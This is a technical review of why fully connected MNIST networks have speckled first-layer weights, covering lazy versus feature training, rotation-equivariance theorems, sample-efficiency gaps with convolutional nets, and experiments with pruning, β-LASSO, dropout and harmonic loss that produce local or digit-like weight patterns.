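In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) tested whether lazy training makes networks inaccurate. If it did, an accurate digit network could hardly be lazy. They trained fully connected networks, most with three middle layers, on 10,000 images from data sets including MNIST, and split the ten classes into two groups to make the task a yes-or-no question. They subtracted the untrained network's output, so that every network started from zero, then multiplied the result by α, which they varied over eleven orders of magnitude. They trained each network until it classified every training image correctly by some margin, and repeated this from 10 to 20 starting points per setting to average out the effect of the initial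 weights.

The product of α and the square root of the width determined the regime. When it was large, the kernel barely changed, and the test error matched that of a network with its kernel frozen at the start. When the product was well below 1, the kernel changed by more than its initial size.

The fully connected networks did better with lazy training on MNIST, handwritten letters, pictures of clothes and small colour photographs. The one exception was when Geiger and colleagues reduced each MNIST image to its first ten principal components, the ten weighted sums of pixels that capture the most variation between images. The error was then lower with feature training, but only slightly. A convolutional network did better with feature training on the colour photographs, while its result on clothes was unclear.

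So a digit classifier doesn't need to clean up its first layer to be accurate, as Liu and colleagues' untrained layers already suggested.

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. They argue that feature training pulls the neurons towards a few directions that suit the particular training images, and that a function built from few directions has more kinks. But slightly bending or stretching a digit hardly changes the right answer, so a good classifier's output should vary smoothly under such deformations. They measured how much the output changed when they shifted pixels by about one position on average, relative to how much it changed when they added random noise of the same size. On all three image sets, lazy networks were less sensitive to the deformations than feature-trained networks.

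They also report that feature training helps by making the network insensitive to pixels at the edge of the image, but on their data the loss of smoothness outweighed this benefit. The regime that removes edge speckle from weight pictures may therefore be the less accurate one.

The finding depends on the amount of data. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues trained networks on fresh images at every step, so the networks could not overfit to a fixed training set. For digits, they used MNIST-1M, an enlarged set made with an image generator. Given enough training time, networks pushed strongly towards feature training usually matched or beat those with an ordinary setting, which contradicts the results with repeated images. The advantage of lazy training thus seems specific to small, fixed training sets. Most networks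 trained on MNIST see the same images many times, which is closer to Geiger's conditions than to an endless supply of new images.

### Which regime small digit networks are in

Accuracy doesn't settle the matter, so the test is how far the weights move. Shi and colleagues studied this in a two-layer network of width 50 trained to tell zeros from ones. They computed the cosine of the angle between every pair of neurons' weight vectors and drew a map that places similar neurons close together. The neurons started out scattered and gathered into two clusters during training. Lazy training can't produce these clusters, because neurons that keep their random initial directions stay scattered.

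The update formula explains why there should be two clusters. With a single yes-or-no output, each neuron has one outgoing weight, and its error signal is that weight times the network's error on the image. All neurons therefore accumulate roughly the same blend of images, something like ones minus zeros, or its negative, depending on the sign of the outgoing weight. The blends otherwise differ only because different images activate different neurons. With ten digits, each neuron has ten outgoing weights, so it accumulates its own mixture of digits. The experiment is thus good evidence that a small network's weights can move far from their initial values on an easy task, but weaker evidence that this happens in a network that classifies all ten digits.

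In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a network with three layers of 256 neurons on all ten MNIST digits, then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights and left the rest as trained. Resetting the first layer seriously harmed performance, while resetting later layers did little harm. In narrower networks the later layers mattered too. The first layer's learned change is therefore essential, but the test doesn't show that the change is large, since undoing a small change in the right directions would do just as much harm. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between how far a layer's weights had moved and how much resetting them harmed performance.

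By a rough estimate from Geiger et al.'s measurements, small digit networks fall between feature training and the frozen-kernel regime, with the narrowest closest to feature training. An ordinary network has an α of about 1, so the product that decides the regime, α√width, is about 4 for 16 neurons per layer, 16 for 256, and 45 for 2,000. In their main experiments, the test error settled at the frozen-kernel value only when this product reached about 1,000, which would take a million neurons per layer at α = 1. These numbers apply only loosely to digit networks because the networks in the experiments had no biases and learned a two-group task from fewer images.

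Small digit networks are probably not fully lazy. Shi and colleagues say that practical networks in general are usually too small for the lazy regime. How far a given network has moved towards feature training is much less certain, because it depends on the width, the size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the length of training. Anyone who saves the initial weights can find out by subtracting them from the final weights and comparing the length of the difference with the length of the initial weights. In the constructed example, the learned change is 87% as long as the initial weights, which is far from lazy, but the picture would still be full of speckle.

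## Theory: why training has no preference for neighbouring pixels

A person recognises a stroke because its pixels lie side by side, but a fully connected layer has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Its 784 inputs form a list, and any fixed order would work equally well.

### Shuffled pixels

If the 784 pixel positions are shuffled into the same random order in every training and test image, the digits look like static to a person, but a fully connected network learns them as well as before. A neuron's sum w·x doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the weights in the same way as the pixels leaves every pre-activation unchanged. The weights stay matched during training, because each step adds a multiple of an image to them, and a shuffled image adds the same numbers in shuffled positions. The initial weights are drawn independently from a single distribution,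 so a shuffled set is exactly as likely as the original. Training on shuffled digits therefore produces the same networks with the same probabilities, except that their weight pictures are shuffled.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran this experiment on three sets of images and measured the accuracy on test images:

| | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, shuffled | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, shuffled |
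|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Clothes | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| Colour photographs | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

Shuffling the pixels removes the convolutional network's advantage, because each filter covers a small patch whose pixels now come from all over the image. *Position* (2025) reports a similar loss for a much larger convolutional network, whose error on digits rose from about 2% to 4–6%.

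The symmetry applies to the range of outcomes over all random initial weights, so two individual runs can still differ. On the photographs, Ivan's two fully connected networks differed by 0.14 percentage points overall but by 6.9 points on birds.

### Rotated inputs

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove a stronger result about rotations. An image is a point in a space with 784 axes, one for each pixel. Rotating this space is different from turning the picture on its side, which only reorders the pixels. A general rotation replaces every pixel value with a weighted mixture of all of them. With just two pixels, for example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). In symbols, it multiplies x by an orthogonal matrix U, which preserves all dot products: (Ux)·(Uy) = x·y. (Orthogonal matrices also include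 reflections, reorderings and sign flips.)

The theorem assumes Gaussian initial weights, each drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Gradient descent on a fully connected network is then equivariant to rotations, which means that rotating all the training and test images in the same way leaves the probability of each prediction unchanged.

The proof takes a few lines for a single linear neuron, which outputs w·x and has a target yᵢ for each image xᵢ. With squared error, one step of gradient descent gives

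w′ = w − η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Now train a second neuron on the rotated images Uxᵢ, starting from the rotated weights Uw. Its output for each image is (Uw)·(Uxᵢ) = w·xᵢ, so it makes the same errors as the first neuron. Its step gives

Uw − η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) Uxᵢ = Uw′.

The second neuron's weights are still the rotated version of the first neuron's, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. In practice the second neuron would draw its own initial weights rather than start from Uw. But independent Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so Uw is exactly as likely as w.

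The argument extends to every first-layer neuron in a larger network, whatever the network's depth, width or activation function. A training step adds ηδx to a neuron's weights, and the error signal δ depends on the image only through the first layer's pre-activations. If the images and the initial weights of all first-layer neurons are rotated in the same way, the pre-activations and error signals are the same as in the original run. Each neuron's step is then the rotated version of its original step, while the biases and later layers train identically in both runs.

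PyTorch's default initial weights are uniform, not Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly. The difference is probably small for digits, because each initial pre-activation is a sum of many independent random terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian.

### Which training methods have which symmetry

Li and colleagues list the conditions for four kinds of input change. AdaGrad is an older optimizer related to Adam. Newton's method uses second derivatives to choose its steps.

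| Change to the inputs | Training method | Initial first-layer weights | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, same distribution | L1 or L2 |
| Sign flips | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric around zero | L1 or L2 |
| Rotation | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Independent Gaussian | L2 |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

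A network has a symmetry only if its training method, initial weights and penalty all have it. Plain gradient descent also has the symmetries in the first two rows, but adding an L1 penalty removes the rotational symmetry.

An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is the squared length of the weight vector, so rotation doesn't change it. Rotation can change an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values. That sum is 1 for the weights (1, 0) but 1.41 for the rotated weights (0.71, 0.71), so an L1 penalty favours weight vectors with many zeros. Momentum preserves the rotation symmetry because it only adds up past gradients, which all rotate together.

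Adam does not preserve the rotation symmetry because it squares each entry of the gradient separately. As Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Reordering the entries or flipping their signs causes no mismatch, because reordering gives the same result before or after squaring, and squaring removes the signs. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about η, whatever the gradient's size. For a gradient of (1, 0), only the first weight moves, by η. For the rotated gradient (0.71, 0.71), both weights move by η, whereas rotating the original step would move each by 0.71η.

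This can change what a network learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained small ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. On the original points, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one. When the points were rotated by less than six degrees, it learned a straight line that was worse than the line gradient descent found.

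Adam and L1 penalties treat the pixel axes as special, but they apply the same rule to every pixel, regardless of which pixels are adjacent. For example, Adam's boost for rarely inked pixels depends on how often a pixel has ink, not on where it is. None of the usual ways to train a fully connected network has a built-in preference for strokes.

### The cost in training examples

Without such a preference, a network needs more examples to learn certain tasks. Ng (2004) made an early form of this argument in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. A training method that is unaffected by rotations of the data does not favour a rule that uses one input over a rule that uses a mixture of all of them. Ng proved that for every such method there is a task in which only one input matters, yet the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number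 of inputs. Ng counts neural networks with Gaussian initial weights among these methods. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty avoids the problem. In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, it stayed accurate, while logistic regression with an L2 penalty approached chance accuracy.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a task in which each image has a single nonzero pixel, either +1 or −1, and the label is that pixel's sign. If a training method is unaffected by rotations of the input space, its prediction for a new image can depend only on the training labels and on dot products between images. When the new image's nonzero pixel was blank in every training image, its dot products with those images are all zero whichever sign the pixel has. The prediction therefore can't depend on the sign, and it is wrong half the time. With 784 pixels and fewer than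 392 training images, this happens for at least half of new images, so the network misclassifies at least a quarter overall. A network that applied one shared weight to every pixel could learn the task from a single example.

Their main theorem concerns images of Gaussian noise with d pixels, labelled by which half of the pixels, first or second, has the larger sum of squares. Any rotation-equivariant method needs on the order of d² examples to learn this rule, while a suitable convolutional network needs a constant number, however large d is. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so a rotation-equivariant method that learns this rule must learn every rotated version of it equally well. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles, so the method must distinguish very many versions, and each label supplies at most one bit of information.

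This result is stronger than Ng's because the gap is larger and the same task is hard for every rotation-equivariant method, whereas Ng's proof allows a different hard task for each method. But the convolutional network in the proof has an unfair advantage, because it squares its inputs and pools them over exactly the two halves that the label compares. Li and colleagues also tested more ordinary convolutional networks, using labels that compared two colour channels. These networks consistently beat fully connected ones, both on noise and on real photographs.

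For Adam and L1 penalties, they prove a smaller gap using a task about adjacency. Each image is a row of d pixels that wraps around at the ends, with two white pixels that are either next to each other or separated by one pixel. Any method unaffected by pixel order needs at least d/10 examples to reach an error rate of 25%, or 79 examples for a row of 784 pixels. A convolutional network can learn the task perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability.

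Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, object that the task with sums of squares looks nothing like real vision. In their own task, an image consists of k patches of d pixels each. One random patch contains a faint signal, the rest is noise, and the label is the signal's sign. They also consider locally connected networks, in which each neuron sees one patch but has its own weights. For an image of 784 pixels in 16 patches of 49, the bounds are as follows, without constants and logarithmic factors:

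| Network | Examples needed | With k = 16, d = 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 12,544 |
| Locally connected | at most k(k + d) | 1,040 |
| Convolutional | at most k + d | 65 |

A fully connected network has to learn where the patches are and then learn the signal separately in each one. With local connections it no longer has to locate the patches, and shared weights let it learn the signal once for all of them. Locality can also matter without weight sharing. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that locally connected networks do as well as convolutional ones if the label depends on a short run of neighbouring inputs.

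MNIST is much easier than these constructed tasks. For 784 pixels, d² is about 615,000, ten times the number of training images, yet fully connected networks misclassify fewer than 2% of the test digits. The digits are centred, so their strokes vary little in position, and their pixels are correlated, unlike those of random noise.

### Why the symmetry does not predict noise

Equivariance relates two training runs on different data. Shuffling the images shuffles the weight pictures, but this doesn't determine what the pictures look like when the images are normal. The weights therefore need not look random just because training has no preference for strokes.

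A simple counterexample is a rule that sets a neuron's weights to the average of all the sevens in the training set. Rotating the images rotates the average with them, so the rule is fully equivariant, yet the weights look like a blurred 7. A more realistic case is the deep belief network that Testolin and colleagues trained. Its learning rule also doesn't depend on the order of the pixels, yet its first layer developed spots and short strokes.

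In both cases the structure comes from the images. In *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007) treated the pixel positions as unknown, measured how strongly each pair of pixels was correlated across images, and drew a map that placed strongly correlated pixels close together. About a thousand images contained enough information about adjacency to recover the approximate layout of about a thousand pixels. For MNIST, they had to leave out the pixels near the border that hardly ever vary.

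Gradient descent is sensitive to these correlations. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) work out the order in which a linear model with squared error learns. After time t, the weight along a direction in which the images have strength λ is e^(−λt) times its initial value plus 1 − e^(−λt) times its best value. At t = 3, training is 95% complete along a direction with λ = 1 but only 3% complete along one with λ = 0.01. In digits, the strongest directions are smooth patterns and the weakest include fine speckle. Training therefore adds smooth patterns first, although it does not use any information about which pixels are adjacent.

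Wadia and colleagues tested how much networks rely on this ordering by whitening the images, a linear transformation that gives the data equal variance in every direction. Networks trained on whitened images did worse on new images. In the extreme case, there are no more images than pixels and the training and test images are whitened together, which makes all the images perpendicular to one another. A rotation-equivariant network then learns nothing that helps with the test images.

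The symmetry rules out one possible source of strokes, a preference built into the network or its training, but it doesn't explain the speckle. We need experiments to find out whether the digits themselves produce strokes, blobs or something else. The symmetry also predicts that if we train networks on shuffled digits and then put their weights back in the normal pixel order, the pictures should have the same blobs and speckle, on average, as those of networks trained on normal digits.

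### Rotating the neurons instead

The theorem shows that training works equally well in any rotated coordinate system for the inputs. It does not cover rotations of the neurons, so it does not imply that single neurons are arbitrary. The first layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where each row of W is one neuron's weight picture. If the inputs are rotated, training produces WUᵀ instead of W, where Uᵀ reverses the rotation. Every neuron's picture changes, but its pre-activation for each image stays the same. A neuron that responded only to sevens now responds only to the rotated versions of those inputs. Its picture can therefore look like a blurred 7 in one coordinate system and like noise in another, although the neuron is equally selective in both.

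Rotating the neurons means replacing Wx + b with R(Wx + b), which mixes the pre-activations of different neurons before ReLU acts on them. The next layer generally can't undo this. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that the only invertible linear changes a later layer can reverse after a ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs.

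They checked this on a five-layer convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, which has channels in place of single neurons. In one version they randomly reordered and rescaled a layer's channels, and in another they randomly rotated them. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. Rotation reduced accuracy significantly more. So the ReLU makes the neurons a privileged basis, which the pixels are not under gradient descent.

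## Controlled experiments: when local or digit-like patterns appear

Ordinary training gives a fully connected network no preference for neighbouring pixels, but researchers have obtained compact, local weight patterns in such networks by changing the images or by removing or penalising weights. Changing the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, has also produced pictures that look like whole digits. Most of these experiments used artificial images or photographs, so it isn't obvious which results carry over to handwritten digits.

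### Images with sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network with 100 first-layer neurons to sort artificial 28 by 28 images of random blotches into two classes, fine and coarse. Pixels have similar values over a typical distance of 2.8 pixels in the fine class and 5.6 in the coarse class. Each training step used a new image, and the network learned to classify more than 98% of images correctly.

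To make an image, Ingrosso and Goldt drew a blurry random pattern z, in which every pixel follows a bell curve and nearby pixels have similar values. They then changed each pixel to

x = erf(g·z/√2) / Z.

The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The constant Z keeps the overall contrast the same, and the gain g controls the sharpness. With g = 3, a z of 0.1 becomes 0.24 and a z of 1 becomes 0.997 before the division by Z. Most pixels therefore end up near one of two extremes, and the blotches have sharp edges, whereas a very small g leaves the image blurry.

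After training, about half the neurons detected coarse blotches and had local receptive fields, meaning their weights were large only in one small region of the image. The other half detected fine blotches and had weights that alternated rapidly across the whole image. Similar local fields appeared when the network used ReLU, and when the outgoing weights were trained rather than fixed as in the main experiment.

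Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance, meaning that each pair of pixels varied together as strongly as in the original images. The Gaussian images had no sharp edges, because a sharp edge is a relationship among many pixels at once. The network was slightly less accurate, and none of its neurons became local. Their weights formed waves that spanned the image.

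The local fields also took time to appear. In a version with eight neurons, a network trained on Gaussian images at first did as well on the sharp-edged images as a network trained on the sharp-edged images themselves. Their performance diverged after about 40,000 steps, around when the weights of the network trained on sharp-edged images began to concentrate. Networks of this kind seem to learn from correlations between pairs of pixels first and from sharp edges later.

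### Measuring concentration

To avoid judging the pictures by eye, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a measure from physics:

IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)².

The weights (1, 1, 1, 1) have an IPR of 4/4² = 0.25, while (2, 0, 0, 0), a vector of the same length, has an IPR of 16/4² = 1. If k weights have equal size and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/k. For a neuron with 784 weights, this gives:

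| Weights | IPR |
|---|---|
| All 784 of equal size | 0.0013 |
| Random, from a bell curve | about 0.004 |
| Equal in a 5 by 5 patch, zero elsewhere | 0.04 |
| Equal at 25 scattered pixels, zero elsewhere | 0.04 |
| One nonzero weight | 1 |

The third and fourth rows have the same value because the formula doesn't depend on where the weights are. A high IPR therefore means that a few weights dominate, but not that they are next to each other. A neuron in a digit classifier with a few very large weights at edge pixels that rarely contain ink would have a high IPR without having a local receptive field.

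### How one patch outgrows the rest

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, explain the effect of sharp edges for a network with a single ReLU neuron. Early in training, each weight changes at a rate proportional to

φ(a) − a shrinking term.

Here a is an average of the weights around that pixel, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Neighbouring weights matter because neighbouring pixels vary together, so images that raise one weight tend to raise its neighbours. The shrinking term limits the overall size of the weights, and φ mainly determines their shape.

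φ depends on how a single pixel's values are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, their formula gives φ(a) = √(2/π)·a, a straight line. If the pixel is always −1 or 1, it gives φ(a) = erf(a/√(2(1 − a²))), which lies above that line:

| Average of nearby weights, a | φ(a), bell-curve pixels | φ(a), two-valued pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

When pixel values follow a bell curve, a patch whose average weight is eight times another's also has weights that grow eight times as fast, so the ratio between the two stays the same. When pixels take only two values, the larger weights grow about ten times as fast, so the ratio keeps increasing until one patch holds most of the weight.

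Lufkin and colleagues summarised the distribution of pixel values by its excess kurtosis. For a pixel with an average of zero, this is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x², minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve and −2, the lowest possible value, for a pixel that is −1 or 1 equally often. It is positive for a pixel that is usually near zero but occasionally takes extreme values. They predicted local fields when the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative and none when it is sufficiently positive. Simulations of single neurons, with 30 random starts per setting, matched this prediction. The IPR was close to 1 on the negative side and close to 0 on the positive side, almost regardless of the initial weights.

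Training on non-Gaussian images does not always produce local weights. Multiplying each Gaussian image by its own random contrast can make the kurtosis of a neuron's pre-activation infinite, but it creates no sharp edges. When Lufkin and colleagues trained a neuron on such images, its weights formed a wave, as their theory predicted.

The theory is less reliable for complete networks. In a network with ten neurons and adjustable outgoing weights, Lufkin and colleagues found that some neurons stayed wavelike even though the excess kurtosis was clearly negative.

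### Do digits meet the conditions?

Digits may not produce local fields even though pen strokes have sharp edges. The theory that predicts such fields assumes that every part of the image has the same statistics, and that swapping light and dark around the average gives an equally likely image. Centred digits on a blank background violate both assumptions.

A rough calculation shows how uneven digits are. If a pixel is either blank or fully inked, and has ink in a fraction p of the images, its excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6:

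| Share of images with ink at the pixel | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2 |
| 21% | about 0 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 95 |

The most frequently inked pixels near the centre are therefore on the side that favours local fields, while pixels near the edge are far on the other side. The theory makes no prediction for data that mix both kinds of pixel.

The task also differs from digit classification. A neuron can measure how coarse the blotches are from any small part of the image, so a local field is enough. Digits differ in where their ink is, so comparing distant parts of the image can help. For example, a neuron that helps separate 4 from 9 might respond to a closed top, but it could also use differences in slant or width across the image.

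The amount of data might also matter. In one experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt used a fixed set of 40 million images, more than 600 times the size of MNIST's training set. For digits, though, more data doesn't seem to make much difference. Erhan and colleagues trained on an endless supply of distorted digits and got much the same weight pictures as with ordinary MNIST.

Ingrosso and Goldt write that fully connected networks don't develop this structure on their own when they learn to classify real images. But their experiment shows that ordinary gradient descent can produce local fields in a fully connected network, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the blotches and speckle. The experiment doesn't identify which difference between their images and digits is responsible for the different result.

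### Removing small weights

Some local structure may be present in a trained network but hidden by noise. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, looked for it in a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained it on almost 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each first-layer neuron has 3,072 weights. They used iterative magnitude pruning, which works as follows:

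1. Train the network for 100,000 steps.
2. In each layer, remove the 30% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Return the surviving weights to the values they had after the first 1,000 steps of the original run.
4. Train again without the removed weights, and repeat.

After n rounds, a fraction 0.7ⁿ of the weights is left. Thirteen rounds leave about 1%, or an average of 31 weights per first-layer neuron.

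Pruning 99% of the weights raised the network's accuracy from under 9% to over 12%. Both figures are low because the network had to sort tiny images into 1,000 classes, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

Some neurons kept far more than 31 weights, and removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the sparsely connected ones. The highly connected neurons' masks, the patterns of surviving weights, were mostly compact patches or short lines. Many of the lines had positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, like the edge detectors in convolutional networks. Neurons in the middle of the ranking, with about 20 weights each, had no such clear shapes.

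The pruning rule depends only on the size of each weight, not its position, so the local patterns must come from training. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) also tried removing 97% of the weights in one go. The resulting masks were noisier and less local than those from repeated pruning, but clearly more local than masks from random removal. Pruning in one go depends only on the weights of an ordinary trained network, so those weights must already have had some local structure beneath the noise, which repeated pruning made sharper. Pellegrini and Biroli (2022) also describe pruning as denoising in the title of their published version, *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge*.

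### What pruning needs to find local patterns

Pruning didn't always find local patterns, even with the same network and method. When Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training set in stages to 2% of its original size, pruning eventually stopped improving accuracy. The masks became nearly random, and the number of weights left per neuron matched what removing weights at random would produce. They suggest that with little data, random fluctuations in the weights become as large as the useful patterns, so the size of a weight no longer indicates whether it matters.

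The labels were just as important. Pellegrini and Biroli merged the 1,000 classes into ten groups, once by meaning (such as dogs and devices) and once arbitrarily, using the same images both times. Accuracy exceeded 36% and the masks were local when the groups were meaningful, but accuracy reached only 13% and the masks looked random when they were arbitrary. Photographs are therefore not enough to produce local patterns, because the network also needs a task it can learn rather than memorise.

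Redman and colleagues tested whether sharp edges matter here too. They pruned networks trained on Gaussian data with the same averages and covariance as the photographs. After ten rounds, the masks showed no obvious structure. Redman and colleagues also measured the distances between surviving pixels connected to the same neuron, because the IPR ignores position. By this measure, the masks were much more spread out than those from the real photographs.

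Redman and colleagues also propose a mechanism. For each weight, they computed the kurtosis of the neuron's pre-activation with and without it. On average, removing the weights pruned in a given round moved the pre-activations further from a bell curve, while removing weights that survived until later rounds would have had the opposite effect. For example, removing the weights pruned in round eight at any earlier stage would have made the pre-activations more like a bell curve, and the effect reversed only after round seven. They conclude that each round makes the network more sensitive to sharp edges, which then makes the next round's masks more local. They considered weights one at a time and averaged the results over many weights, and they acknowledge that checking every combination is infeasible.

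Redman and colleagues found local masks when the excess kurtosis of the pre-activations was positive, while Lufkin and colleagues' condition for local weights is negative excess kurtosis in the pixels. The opposite signs need not conflict, because they describe different quantities. Lufkin and colleagues' random-contrast example shows that the kurtosis of the pre-activations is a poor guide to whether weights become local.

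It isn't clear how much of this applies to digits. Han and colleagues' pruned digit network kept weights mainly in the centre of the image, which shows where the informative pixels are, but not whether any one neuron kept a compact patch. Digit networks classify about 98% of new images correctly, so they have a much stronger signal to learn from than Pellegrini and Biroli's networks, which reached only about 2% accuracy when trained on 5% of their data. That 5% is about as many images as MNIST contains, but the difference in accuracy makes a comparison based on dataset size too pessimistic. A more direct test would be to apply the same repeated pruning to a digit network and measure the distances between surviving pixels.

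### Penalising weights during training

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, removed weights during training with a method called β-LASSO. It adds an L1 penalty and a cut-off, so each step has two parts:

w ← w − η(gradient + λ·sign(w))

w ← 0 if |w| < βλ

The penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, ηλ. The second line then sets the smallest weights to exactly zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again only if a single step takes it past the cut-off.

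Neyshabur tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a wide fully connected network:

| Network and training | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary gradient descent | 78.63% |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty without cut-off | 82.45% |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO with β = 50 | 85.19% |
| Local connections built in, ordinary gradient descent | 85.86% |

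β-LASSO thus closed most of the gap to a network whose neurons could only see small patches. Its neurons also looked similar, with a few nonzero weights in one small area, often separated by gaps. After ordinary training, almost all the weights were nonzero, but neighbouring weights had similar values. As with pruning, the ordinary network had some spatial structure that was hard to see among so many weights.

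Like any L1 penalty, β-LASSO does not depend on the positions of the pixels. However, Neyshabur also trained on altered copies of the photographs, which can bias a network towards patterns that work anywhere in the image. Pellegrini and Biroli avoided such copies for this reason and still found local patterns.

At a pixel that is blank in every digit image, only β-LASSO's penalty changes the weight. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.00001 and β = 50, the weight moves towards zero by one millionth per step and is set to zero once it falls below 0.0005. The largest weights under PyTorch's default settings start at about 0.036, so all the weights at always-blank pixels would be gone after about 35,000 steps, or 38 passes through MNIST in batches of 64. This would clear the corners of the weight pictures, but it wouldn't necessarily turn the blotches in the centre into strokes. The only digits in Neyshabur's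 tests were photographed house numbers, on which β-LASSO raised accuracy from 91.80% to 94.07%.

### Dropout on handwritten digits

Dropout is the clearest example of a change to ordinary training that made the first-layer weights of MNIST networks look more like strokes when drawn as images. Hinton and colleagues attribute the effect to neurons no longer being able to depend on each other. In the nine-pixel example, neurons P and Q together detect the top bar through (2P − Q)/3, which is 0 for a bottom bar because P is 1 and Q is 2. If dropout switches off Q, the result is 0.67, so the next layer receives most of the signal for a top bar even though the image has none. A neuron that detects the top bar by itself doesn't cause this error, so training with dropout favors neurons that are useful on their own.

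The networks with dropout also made fewer mistakes. The best earlier result for a standard network without extra techniques was 160 errors on the 10,000 test digits. Randomly switching off half the neurons reduced this to about 130, and also blanking a random 20% of the pixels reduced it to about 110.

Dropout alone may not explain the change in the pictures, because the training recipe also capped the length of each neuron's weight vector and used a very high initial learning rate. Both affect how much of the initial noise remains visible. Still, the experiment shows that a fully connected network can learn stroke-like patterns from ordinary labelled digits.

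### A loss that produces digit-like pictures

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, changed the loss instead. They used the simplest possible digit classifier, which connects the 784 pixels directly to ten outputs, so each output has a weight picture of its own. The usual cross-entropy loss starts from the dot products wᵢ·x, turns them into probabilities with softmax, and takes −log p for the correct digit. Harmonic loss starts from the distance between the image and each weight vector:

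dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖,

pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ).

The loss is again −log p for the correct digit. The exponent n determines how strongly a small difference in distance affects the probabilities. Suppose an image is at a distance of 6 from the weights for the correct digit and 7 from the weights for each of the other nine. The correct digit then gets a probability of 11% with n = 1 and 89% with n = 28. Baek and colleagues recommend an n of about the square root of the data's dimension.

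After ten passes through the training images, the classifier trained with harmonic loss got 92.49% of test digits right, and the one trained with cross-entropy got 92.50%. The pictures of the harmonic-loss weights resembled an average image of each digit, and most weights near the edge were almost exactly zero. In the cross-entropy pictures, the digits were hard to recognise and the edges were full of nonzero weights.

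The update formulas explain the difference. For an image x of the correct digit, one step of gradient descent changes that digit's weights as follows:

| Loss | New weights |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | w + η(1 − p)x |
| Harmonic | (1 − k)w + kx, where k = ηn(1 − p)/d² |

Cross-entropy leaves the initial noise in place. Harmonic loss moves the weights part of the way towards the image, which also shrinks whatever was there before. Since the weights can't match every 7 at once, they settle on something like a typical 7. (For the wrong digits, the step moves the weights away from the image.)

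A similar argument applies to blank edge pixels. A nonzero weight there adds the same amount to the squared distance from every image, so the distance to the closest images grows by the largest proportion. Those images mostly show the correct digit, so the loss is generally lowest when the weight is zero. Under cross-entropy, the weight of an always-blank pixel has no effect on the loss.

Both classifiers draw linear boundaries between digits, despite their different formulas. The squared distance between an input x and a digit's weight vector w is ‖w‖² + ‖x‖² − 2w·x, and ‖x‖² is the same for all ten weight vectors. The nearest weight vector is therefore the one with the largest value of w·x − ‖w‖²/2, which is a linear classifier with a bias of −‖w‖²/2. So two linear classifiers can have almost identical accuracy even when only one has weights that form recognisable pictures.

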